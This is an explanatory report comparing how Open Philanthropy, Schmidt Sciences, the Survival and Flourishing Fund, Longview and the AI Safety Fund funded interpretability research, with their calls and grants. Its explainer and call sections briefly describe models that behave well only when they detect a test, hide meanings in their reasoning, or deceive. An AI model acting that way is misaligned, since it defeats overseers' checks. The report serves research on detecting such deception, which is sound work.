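# Funding for interpretability research beyond Open Philanthropy: Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund

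## The funders, the research and how to tell diversifying from mirroring

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model does by looking at what happens inside it. AI companies do much of this work themselves. Academics and small nonprofits rely heavily on philanthropy, and the largest philanthropic funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

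Four smaller funders have put money into the field: the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body runs. Having more funders doesn't necessarily widen the field, because if all five like the same ideas and the same few research groups, none of the others will fund an idea that Open Philanthropy turns down. The question is whether the other four diversified, by backing subjects and people that Open Philanthropy did not back or backed only later, or mirrored it by paying for what it already supported.

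### Looking inside a model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic before it produces the next word. The numbers that come out of each layer are the model's internal activity. The arithmetic is determined by the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but their meaning is not obvious because no engineer chose them.

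White-box methods use a model's weights and internal activity, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. To test whether a model sometimes lies, a black-box researcher might ask it the same question in ten different wordings and look for contradictions, while a white-box researcher would compare the internal activity behind its true and false answers. The difference matters to funders because any customer can run black-box tests on a commercial model, but white-box work needs the weights, which the leading American companies mostly keep private. University groups therefore do most of their white-box work on models whose developers publish the weights.

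The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property. To build one for falsehood, they collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a matching list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that w·h + b is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activity carries information about truth, or about something that usually goes along with it. For instance, a probe can end up detecting the word "not" if the false statements in the training set contained it more often. Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

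A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round that. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the activity h as a combination of a few "features" out of a stock of many thousands, and then rebuilds h from those features alone. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activity, each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalizes heavy use of features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time but makes the rebuild less accurate. Researchers hope to name each feature, such as "legal language" or "flattery", by reading the texts that activate it. The names can be wrong, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild stays unexplained.

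Steering means changing a model's behaviour by making targeted changes to its activity or weights. To make a model less flattering, researchers might take its average activity over flattering answers, subtract its average over blunt ones, and then subtract the resulting direction from the model's activity while it runs. If the flattery drops, they have some evidence that the direction helps cause it, which a probe alone can't provide. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the specific internal features and computations that cause a behaviour.

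Several funders also care about chain-of-thought faithfulness. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and faithfulness is how far that written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test it by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. This is a black-box test of a claim about the inside of the model, so the subject is a borderline case of interpretability research.

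Safety researchers want white-box tools mainly because a model's outputs can be misleading. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass every black-box test it detects. Its internal activity might differ in a way that a probe could catch, but interpretability researchers themselves disagree about whether such tools are reliable enough to depend on.

### Five funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), after about two years of funding AI safety. Its staff find and choose most of the grants. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the new name as part of a shift towards serving many donors, in which its programme areas became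 funds that other people can pay into. That shift is partial so far. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given since the beginning, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Schmidt Sciences funds mostly academic science, with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. It launched its AI safety programme in 2025 with awards to 27 projects, and it invites research proposals through public calls. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that the programme is needed because the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial reasons to do the foundational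 part, while academics who could do it lack support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made its first grants in late 2019. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, but he leaves much of the choice of grants to others. In 2025, twelve evaluators judged the applications, software turned their judgements into grant amounts (a method called the "S-process"), and Tallinn made some final adjustments, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

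Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich people on where to give. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and Open Philanthropy provided early operating support. Longview's *Grantmaking* says that staff recommend a grant only if at least two of them regard it as exceptional, and that the donor then decides. Longview also controls some money directly. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, its private pool for AI raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. From August 2022, the public could give to a separate, much smaller pool. Longview is now closing that pool and says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it is doing so because its strength lies in advising major donors.

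Unlike the other three funders, the AI Safety Fund gets part of its money from the companies whose models its grantees study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says the fund dates from October 2023 and totals a little over $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the philanthropic backers, so the four funders are not wholly separate. A nonprofit called the Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum has managed it directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists the latest group, eleven grantees chosen from more than 100 applicants.

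### How much each one gives

Coefficient publishes the clearest figures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It more than doubled that in 2025, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For the other funders, the best available numbers are published totals, which often cover more than AI, and rough outside estimates. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives a 2025 figure of over $50 million, which covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons and pandemics.

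| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Published by Coefficient Giving for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $60 million | about $350 million | Outside estimates for AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million recommended | $20–40 million expected | Published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for all causes |
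| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | about $20 million | Announced size of its first safety programme; outside estimate for 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | over $5 million | no figure | Published by the Frontier Model Forum for the December 2025 awards |

Longview's 2026 figure is the least reliable one here. It is based on a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives roughly $350 million for the year, but a single very large gift in the spring would badly distort the estimate. The 2025 estimate is based on a Longview staff member's figure of over $60 million, which may include causes other than AI.

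The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes grants for biosecurity and other matters far from AI, and $9.71 million of the total consisted of promises to match what the recipients raised elsewhere. Its giving also varies from year to year. The rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023, including $9.62 million that a separate programme organised, and about $24 million for 2024. The fund has usually given at or above the top of its own forecasts, so its forecast of $20–40 million for 2026 could prove low.

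The four smaller funders together total about $110 million for 2025, even with all of that non-AI money included. This is less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety. These sums are for AI safety as a whole, and interpretability gets only a small part of each. A small funder can therefore still matter a great deal to interpretability, which is one reason to look at individual grants.

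### Three tests and a rival explanation

Under the subject test, a funder diversified if it paid for kinds of interpretability research that Open Philanthropy did not. The result depends on how narrowly those kinds are defined. Grouping every grant here under "interpretability" would show no diversification, while treating each grant as its own kind would make every funder look original. The sensible level of detail is roughly that of the methods and aims described above. A grant for probes that detect deception would then differ in kind from a grant to map a model's features for its own sake, but two grants for SAEs on different models would not.

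A funder passes the grantee test if it backed research groups that Open Philanthropy had not. It can pass this test and still fail the subject test, for example by funding a professor with no previous safety funding to work on the most fashionable method in the field. Such a grant still adds some diversity, because one more group now has the skills and perhaps its own ideas about what to do next. The main difficulty is that Coefficient does not list every grant it makes, so "never funded by Open Philanthropy" can only mean that there is no public record of a grant.

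The timing test checks which funder came first when two backed the same subject or group. A funder that moved before Open Philanthropy can't have been copying its grant, but one that moved later may only have started funding later. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety since 2015, and Schmidt Sciences launched its programme a decade later, so Schmidt Sciences could hardly have been first to anything already under way in 2021. The test is fair to the younger funders only on subjects that arose after they opened. Small gaps deserve little weight, because months can pass between a decision and its announcement, and funders may well talk to each other in between.

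All three tests share a weakness. Funders read the same papers, so they may agree without following each other. If a striking result on SAEs appears in May and two foundations are paying for SAE work by December, each may have decided separately because of the result. Funders can also lose enthusiasm separately. In the forum thread *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that mechanistic interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have been doing instead, and wished that people had taken a more pragmatic attitude to interpretability earlier. Funders who heard that view from researchers they trusted could all move away from basic work in the same year without coordinating.

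A few forum comments are weak evidence for this, and the same thread also contains some evidence against it. Braun, an interpretability researcher, opened the thread by complaining that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". If Braun is right, funders help decide what is in the literature, so a second funder who responds to published results is responding partly to the first funder's earlier choices.

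Public records will seldom settle which of these happened, but they can suggest which is more likely. Agreement soon after an influential paper is weak evidence, whereas a funder that takes up a subject right after an Open Philanthropy call for proposals, with no new result in between, looks more like a follower. Disagreement is easier to interpret. A funder that keeps paying for a method after others have lost interest in it, or takes up one that few people are writing about, has clearly decided for itself, whether or not the choice was a good one.

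### How to count a grant

Comparing grant lists requires a fixed rule for what counts as interpretability, because a loose definition can be adjusted to fit a preferred conclusion. This report sorts each project grant into one of four classes by its stated purpose. Basic interpretability aims to understand model internals, whether or not the work has a particular safety use. Applied interpretability uses model internals for a stated task, such as detecting deception. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is a separate class because it is a borderline case. Everything else is "none of these", including black-box evaluations, even those useful for safety. The report leaves general support, meaning money for an organisation as a whole, unclassified when the organisation does mixed work.

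One project on the Schmidt Sciences list is "Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination". Contamination happens when a test's questions appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. The project counts as applied interpretability because it has a stated task, finding contaminated tests, though the first two words of its title might suggest basic research.

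The second example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation of $276,000 for Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Some of that work is interpretability and some is closer to the mathematics of learning. The grant's stated purpose is "General support", so nobody outside Timaeus can tell how the money divides between the two, and the whole sum goes in the separate column. The full amount was not guaranteed, because $206,000 of it was a matching pledge that depended on Timaeus finding other donors. The fund had advanced the other $70,000 before the round ended.

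## What the funders asked for: their calls for proposals compared

A request for proposals (RFP) describes the work a funder wants, while a list of awards also depends on who applied. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund have all published detailed RFPs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy rely more on the judgement of their evaluators and staff, so their grants are better evidence of what they want.

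### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. Its *Request for Proposals* covers 21 research areas. The staff marked the eight they most wanted to fund and three for which they would set a high bar, and warned that the list was biased towards subjects their grant evaluators knew. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Graduate students could apply for computing costs, new professors for money to start a lab, and existing nonprofits for general support.

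Seven of the areas make up a cluster called "model transparency", which holds most of the interpretability research.

| Area | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Use of model internals for realistic tasks, such as steering or finding inputs that trigger bad behaviour | Starred |
| Activation monitoring | Tests of how useful probes are for catching harmful actions | Ordinary |
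| Finding feature representations | Ways to find a model's features, especially ways other than SAEs | Ordinary |
| Toy models | Small, simplified networks that help explain something about large ones | Ordinary |
| Externalizing reasoning | Small models that do most of their reasoning in written text | Ordinary |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Standard tasks for comparing interpretability methods | Ordinary |
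| More transparent architectures | New kinds of language model that are easier to interpret | Dagger |

The starred area covers practical uses of interpretability. Open Philanthropy said that real-world applications had so far been limited and that interpretability methods had seldom beaten black-box ones. In introducing the cluster, its staff also wrote that some approaches "are feasible without an understanding of the model's learned mechanisms". For example, if a probe reliably detects sabotage, a company can use it without knowing how the model plans the sabotage. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund anything from such "useful kludges" to methods that break a model down into components people can understand.

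Open Philanthropy published a longer guide alongside the call, with conditions for each area. Anyone using white-box techniques on a task had to compare them with the strongest available black-box methods. The staff cited one experiment in which using SAE features to steer a model away from biased answers worked no better than careful prompting.

The right comparison for a probe depended on how much labelled data the researchers had. Those with plenty should compare it with a version of the model trained to classify the same behaviour, while those with little could compare it with a model prompted to do the classifying. A probe that lost the comparison could still be useful if it caught things the other method missed. For example, a monitor that only reads the text might catch 70 of 100 deceptive answers and a probe only 60. If the monitor missed 20 of those 60, the two together would catch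 90, and the probe would be worth having as long as it didn't add too many false alarms. The staff were especially interested in probes that track truth and falsehood, because an accurate lie detector would help to catch many other kinds of bad behaviour.

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy regarded sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a significant breakthrough but did not want too much research to go into small improvements to them. Known problems included reconstruction errors that remained even in better SAEs, and a tendency to find oddly specific features instead of general ones. Applicants had to name the limitation they would address, and proposals had a better chance if they departed substantially from existing methods. Suggested projects included searching for features that SAEs miss and splitting up a model's weights instead of its activity. Since the largest funder was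 itself asking for more variety, the others could not widen the field merely by funding something other than SAEs.

Some research areas outside the cluster were also relevant. One starred area concerned misbehaviour too rare to find by testing. If a model does something terrible once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations will probably not reveal it. Researchers might instead work out how the model's internal activity varies across inputs, and use that to estimate how often it would reach a state that produces the terrible output. Another starred area, on models that might hide meanings in their written reasoning, relates to chain-of-thought faithfulness. An unstarred area on the theory of learning included how a model's internal structure develops during training.

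Basic interpretability was therefore eligible in several places, but all the starred white-box work had a stated task. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, has since opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, which was online by September 2026. Because that call is of a different kind, the 2025 documents are the better guide to what the organisation wanted from interpretability researchers.

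### The Schmidt Sciences interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences opened an interpretability pilot programme about a year after Open Philanthropy's call. UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice about the programme to scientists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, dates from late March 2026. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, and told applicants that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a significantly larger investment. It set a deadline of 26 May and promised decisions that summer, but the news items on its home page in late November included no awards from the pilot.

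The pilot's only subject is deception, and applicants were to find ways to detect it in language models and steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences counts a model as deceptive when its words conflict with what it "internally represents to be true", or when its actions conflict with the one it represents as best. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is therefore mistaken if it learned the wrong date, but deceptive if it represents the right one internally. Schmidt Sciences also lists forms of deception other than lying: misleading levels of confidence, the omission of relevant facts, putting agreeableness before truth, tampering with evidence, and false claims about the model's own abilities.

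The definition suits interpretability research, because a black-box test can't directly show what a model represents as true. It also makes detectors harder to build, because researchers need known examples of deception to train and test them on. One approach is to ask the model a question plainly, confirm that it knows the answer, and then ask again in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as a sales conversation. If the answer changes, the researcher labels it deceptive. But the new setting may have changed what the model represents as true, or the model may represent the whole conversation as fiction. A probe trained on these labels could therefore end up detecting sales talk instead of deception.

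Schmidt Sciences divides the work into monitoring, steering and applications. Monitoring includes probes, mechanistic analysis of a model's internal activity, and training that makes a model's reasoning easier to check. Steering projects should reduce deception without unintended side effects, and show this on answers the model itself produces in realistic situations. Applications could include building a dashboard that shows users how truthful an answer seems to be, testing whether truthfulness tools help people who work alongside AI, or studying whether more truthful models improve the results when several AI systems interact.

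The pilot's most demanding condition is that interpretability tools should outperform baselines that don't use the model's weights. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers, but a second model catches 92% by reading the same conversations. The probe's result would show that the first model's internal activity contains information about deception, but not that anyone needs to examine that activity to detect it. Open Philanthropy had set a similar condition. As written, Schmidt Sciences' version is a little stricter, because it doesn't explicitly allow for a probe that does worse than the baseline on its own but improves results when combined with it.

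Schmidt Sciences also welcomed negative results, at least on steering. A project could show where ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples or preferences, consistently works better than any method inspired by interpretability. Researchers have a reason to choose weak baselines if their funder rewards only success, and accepting negative results reduces that incentive.

The pilot differs most clearly from a general interpretability programme in what it excluded. Schmidt Sciences ruled out methods with no clear application to deception, such as research on SAE objectives "that does not evaluate effects on monitoring or ...". Other SAE research was still eligible. A researcher might change the penalty term in an SAE's objective (the formula that its training minimizes) and get a more accurate SAE with the same number of active features. This is progress by the field's usual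 measures, but to qualify for the pilot, the researcher would also have to test whether the new SAE helps detect or reduce deception.

Schmidt Sciences also excluded some subjects that Open Philanthropy had put in its starred area. Open Philanthropy suggested using white-box techniques to find inputs that trigger bad behaviour (adversarial robustness) and to bring out a model's full capabilities (capability elicitation). Schmidt Sciences would not fund work on either subject unless the project also measured an effect on deception. It applied the same rule to general-purpose auditing and to forecasts of how a model will behave in new conditions.

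Schmidt Sciences describes its programme more broadly in *AI Interpretability* than in these rules. It promises to support both basic and applied research, with a particular focus on deception. It also describes a competition between "red teams" and "blue teams", in which the blue teams would have to uncover deceptive behaviour they did not know about in advance. This would be a harder test than the usual one, because researchers who already know what is hidden can keep adjusting a method until it finds it. The pilot's call contains no such competition and leaves little room for basic research, since a general study of how models store knowledge would have to bring in deception to qualify.

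### A broader call with more room for basic research

Basic research had a better chance in another Schmidt Sciences call, the Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which closed nine days before the pilot did. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals in the larger category and preferred teams that brought together several labs.

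The programme has three aims. The first is to explain and forecast misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The second is to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new conditions. The third is to oversee AI systems that outperform their human supervisors and to deal with risks from systems that interact with each other.

None of these aims is specifically about interpretability, but some questions in the accompanying agenda would be hard to answer without looking inside a model. Schmidt Sciences asks how training shapes a model's internal representations, and why a model settles on one solution when many others would fit the training data equally well. A model trained to be helpful might instead learn to seek the user's approval, since helpful answers usually win approval. Schmidt Sciences asks whether researchers could detect this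 inside the model. It also asks whether dangerous capabilities appear suddenly at predictable points during training. Proposals on these questions would not have to produce a detector or steering method, so much of this work would count as basic interpretability.

The agenda also covers some of the same topics as the pilot, but in a more open-ended way. Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector outside the settings where its designers tested it. A probe that works on trivia questions may fail on a long programming task, and a company that wants to release a model needs some reason to think it won't. Other questions are about how faithful written reasoning is, and when interventions on features or other internal mechanisms have advantages over ordinary training. An applicant could propose to make that comparison without promising that the interpretability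 method would do better.

According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a company can join a project but can't lead one. Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. This could make slow, uncertain research risky for a university that has to promise a researcher three years of work, although the foundation will pay several years in advance where the law or a university's rules require it. Like Open Philanthropy, it limits overhead to about a tenth of the budget, much less than many American universities normally charge. Open Philanthropy's call was more flexible about the recipient, since it could also pay to start a new research organisation.

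### Earlier calls for a lie detector

Eric Schmidt had already helped fund a search for lie detectors before either of these calls. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced a $10 million programme, in partnership with Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year $150,000 fellowship. Applicants needed no previous experience of alignment research.

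OpenAI emphasized three directions, one of which was interpretability. It asked how researchers could understand model internals, and whether they could use this understanding to "build an AI lie detector". It listed chain-of-thought faithfulness among other suitable subjects. Its announcement contained none of the conditions about baselines that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences later imposed, so a researcher who simply wanted to understand a model better could reasonably have applied.

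A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic ventures. But OpenAI publicized and ran the programme, so the programme's text is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of Schmidt's. The date shows that interest in lie detection among Schmidt-backed programmes predates Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. It doesn't show that Schmidt led the way, because Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety since 2015.

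Lie detection was also prominent in a programme that the British government launched between Open Philanthropy's call and the Schmidt Sciences pilot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and names Schmidt Sciences among the original backers. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the section on model internals in the project's research agenda, begins with the problem of determining when AI systems are lying.

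### The AI Safety Fund and its rule about deployed models

By contrast, when the AI Safety Fund began making grants in April 2024, its managers said they would fund only projects on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached itself. These grants were for developing new evaluations, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

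The AI Safety Fund followed with open calls in late 2024. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for benchmarks of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and for "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system's help with people who don't. Its biosecurity *RFP* (2024) was mostly about whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, systems that act with some independence, came a month later. Its subjects included proving an agent's identity, detecting tampering, supervising agents at scale, and marking AI-generated media. Projects could last up to a year and receive up to $500,000 under the agents call or $600,000 under the other two. The fund accepted applications from universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission.

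None of the three calls lists interpretability as a subject. The cybersecurity and agents calls also repeat the rule that projects must focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions". If a model is closed, outside researchers can use little besides black-box methods, because the company normally returns only the output. A team would need the company's help to get the internal activity required to train a probe. None of the calls offers such access, even though four leading AI companies had put money into the fund.

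The rule does not necessarily exclude white-box work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Businesses deploy these models too, and a researcher can run the same model on rented computers and record all of its internal activity. But the model must also count as "frontier". The AI Safety Fund links to the Frontier Model Forum's definition, under which a frontier model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. An open-weight model can therefore qualify even if it trails the newest closed models. The small models that academics often study would not qualify, and neither would a network that a researcher trains from scratch to study how its structure forms.

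The biosecurity call shows that the AI Safety Fund had no objection to research on weights. Its eligibility rule covers frontier models, their applications and specialized biological tools, with no clause about deployed versions. The fund asked for better ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model's weights, since existing methods often leave knowledge that clever prompts or a little extra training can recover. It also wanted open-weight models whose safeguards are hard to remove. Both projects require access to weights, and an interpretability researcher might contribute to either. But a team could do them without learning anything about how the model works, so they would count as interpretability only if the method relied on the model's internals.

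The AI Safety Fund may have little further influence on the field. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security.

### Four imaginary proposals

The differences are easier to see if the same researchers apply everywhere. Imagine four proposals, each written before its authors have read any of the calls:

- **A new SAE objective.** A team changes the penalty in an SAE's training formula and measures whether the SAE rebuilds internal activity more accurately with the same number of features.
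- **A deception probe.** A team trains a probe on a large, recent open-weight model and compares it with a monitor that reads only the text of the conversation.
- **A study of structure in training.** A team trains small language models, saves their weights at hundreds of points along the way, and looks for moments when the internal structure changes suddenly.
- **A benchmark of deployed models.** A team measures how well commercial models, used through their public interfaces, can break into practice computer systems.

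| Call | New SAE objective | Deception probe | Structure in training | Benchmark of deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Eric Schmidt, 2023 | Possible | Strong | Possible | Possible |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Fund, cybersecurity, 2024 | No | No | No | Strong |
| AI Safety Fund, agents, 2024 | No | Possible | No | Possible |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Weak | Strong | Possible | No |
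| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot, 2026 | No | Strong | No | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Weak | Possible | Strong | Weak |

These verdicts are judgements about how well each proposal fits the text of each call. Reviewers might have decided otherwise, especially since Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both said they would consider good ideas not on their lists.

The deception probe fits the calls best. It falls within Open Philanthropy's starred area, is almost exactly what the Schmidt Sciences pilot was for, and includes the required comparison. For the Trustworthy AI call, the team would do better to ask when people can rely on such a probe in new conditions. The probe fits the AI Safety Fund's agents call only loosely, but the fund asked for ways to detect agents that operate outside safe limits, and using a recent open-weight model could satisfy the rule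 about deployment.

The SAE team's proposal would have been received most favorably in 2023. Open Philanthropy's staff would have asked which weakness of SAEs the new penalty addresses and why they should pay for such a small change. The proposal as written is ineligible for the pilot, but the team could easily make it plausible by adding an experiment on whether the new SAE helps to detect deception. Some researchers will presumably do this, so future awards for deception projects could go to people who are mainly interested in SAEs.

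The study of structure in training fits the Trustworthy AI call best. Open Philanthropy might also have funded it, as theory or as work on toy models, if the team could explain what the results would reveal about larger models. The study does not fit the pilot because it has no connection to deception.

The benchmark would fare nearly the opposite way with these funders. It involves no interpretability, but it is the kind of project the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call was for. Open Philanthropy would have sent the team to a separate call for capability evaluations. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants to the Trustworthy AI call that new benchmarks would not be competitive without a credible argument for their validity, so the team would have to explain why success on practice systems predicts success against real ones.

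### Did Schmidt Sciences follow Open Philanthropy?

Only one of the four proposals suits Schmidt Sciences' pilot, and it also suits Open Philanthropy's call. Both funders wanted evidence that white-box methods outperform simpler ones on realistic tasks, both were interested in lie detection, and both had little interest in small improvements to SAEs. Schmidt Sciences added some subjects, such as dashboards for users and truthfulness among interacting AI systems. But the core subjects of its pilot were already in Open Philanthropy's call, which came about a year earlier.

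Schmidt Sciences' staff could easily have read that call. Open Philanthropy published the detailed guide on a forum popular with alignment researchers, and its application page listed an earlier Schmidt Sciences safety call among other sources of money. But the calls could also be similar because the two funders prepared them in similar ways. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a research fellowship with Coefficient Giving's team, explains that writing a section of a future RFP usually involves a long literature review and asking many outsiders for their opinions. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* says that experts in universities, industry and nonprofits informed its agenda. The two teams may have read the same disappointing results about SAEs and asked some of the same people what to do next.

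The calls from OpenAI and AISI make the second explanation more plausible, because they show that interest in lie detection extended well beyond Open Philanthropy. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a researcher with an unpopular idea. In 2026, the pilot would have been closed to someone who wanted to improve SAEs for their own sake, whether Schmidt Sciences had copied Open Philanthropy or reached the same view independently.

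The Trustworthy AI call is better evidence of diversifying. Open Philanthropy had included the formation of internal structure in one unstarred area among 21. Schmidt Sciences put the closely related question of how training shapes internal representations under the first of its three aims, and would spend $5 million or more on a single project. Open Philanthropy listed the subject earlier, but a researcher who wanted to spend three years on it would have found more encouragement at Schmidt Sciences.

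## What was funded: the award lists of Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund

By 2026, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences were seeking similar interpretability research, but most of their published awards are older and look much less alike. Open Philanthropy paid several academics to study the internals of models with no particular task in mind. Only one of Schmidt Sciences' first 27 safety projects was clearly about interpretability, and none of the AI Safety Fund's latest eleven appears to be.

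### Open Philanthropy's grants to interpretability researchers

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $14,459,002 to alignment projects that work with deep learning. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* groups the 24 recipients by research direction. Six appear to form the interpretability group: David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Roger Grosse of Toronto, and two researchers with no institution listed, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. Most of the others worked on measuring risks, improving human feedback or making models truthful.

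Open Philanthropy did not disclose individual amounts. An even split would give the interpretability group about $3.6 million, but a professor with several doctoral students to pay probably received far more than someone working alone. The group's membership is also uncertain. Seven recipients worked on "truthful and honest AI", which a researcher can pursue by training a model on better examples or by looking for signs of falsehood in its internal activity, and the second approach would be applied interpretability.

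Bau soon received more funding when Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. It also gave $737,000 over two years to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, for work led by Atticus Geiger. That grant covered research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentoring programme. A grant of $230,000 to Leap Labs, an interpretability start-up, is less well documented.

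| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 recipients, April 2022 | $14,459,002 in total | Alignment of deep learning systems; six recipients probably in interpretability | Mixed |
| Northeastern University (Bau) | $562,128 | Interpreting large language models | Basic |
| Geiger's group | $737,000 | Interpretability research, course materials, mentoring | Basic, with teaching |
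| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Interpretability | Unclear |
| University of Maryland (Wiegreffe) | $270,000 | Whether written reasoning will stay useful to supervisors | Chain-of-thought faithfulness |

Most of the grants whose purpose is clear funded basic interpretability. Open Philanthropy seems to have chosen researchers it trusted and left the questions largely to them, since neither Bau's second grant nor Geiger's came with a stated task such as catching deception. In the 2025 call, by contrast, all the starred white-box work had a task attached. But there are too few grants to show how sharp the change was.

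By 2025 the grant titles had become less informative. In one run of 25 Open Philanthropy grants from around the start of that year, no title includes the word "interpretability". The run includes $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research" and $775,000 to a laboratory at Berkeley, and either could include work on model internals. It also includes $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which is unclassified because it counts as general support. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy was opening a call with a cluster of interpretability areas, so the titles don't show that it had lost interest in the subject.

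Open Philanthropy also funded researchers through other organisations. The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists an award to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for "Explaining Superhuman AI Decisions". Tomlin's project concerns systems that already beat people at games such as chess and Go, and it relies on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The project is hard to classify because the explanations might come from the strong system's internal activity or from a second model that has only studied its moves.

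### A Coefficient grant on written reasoning

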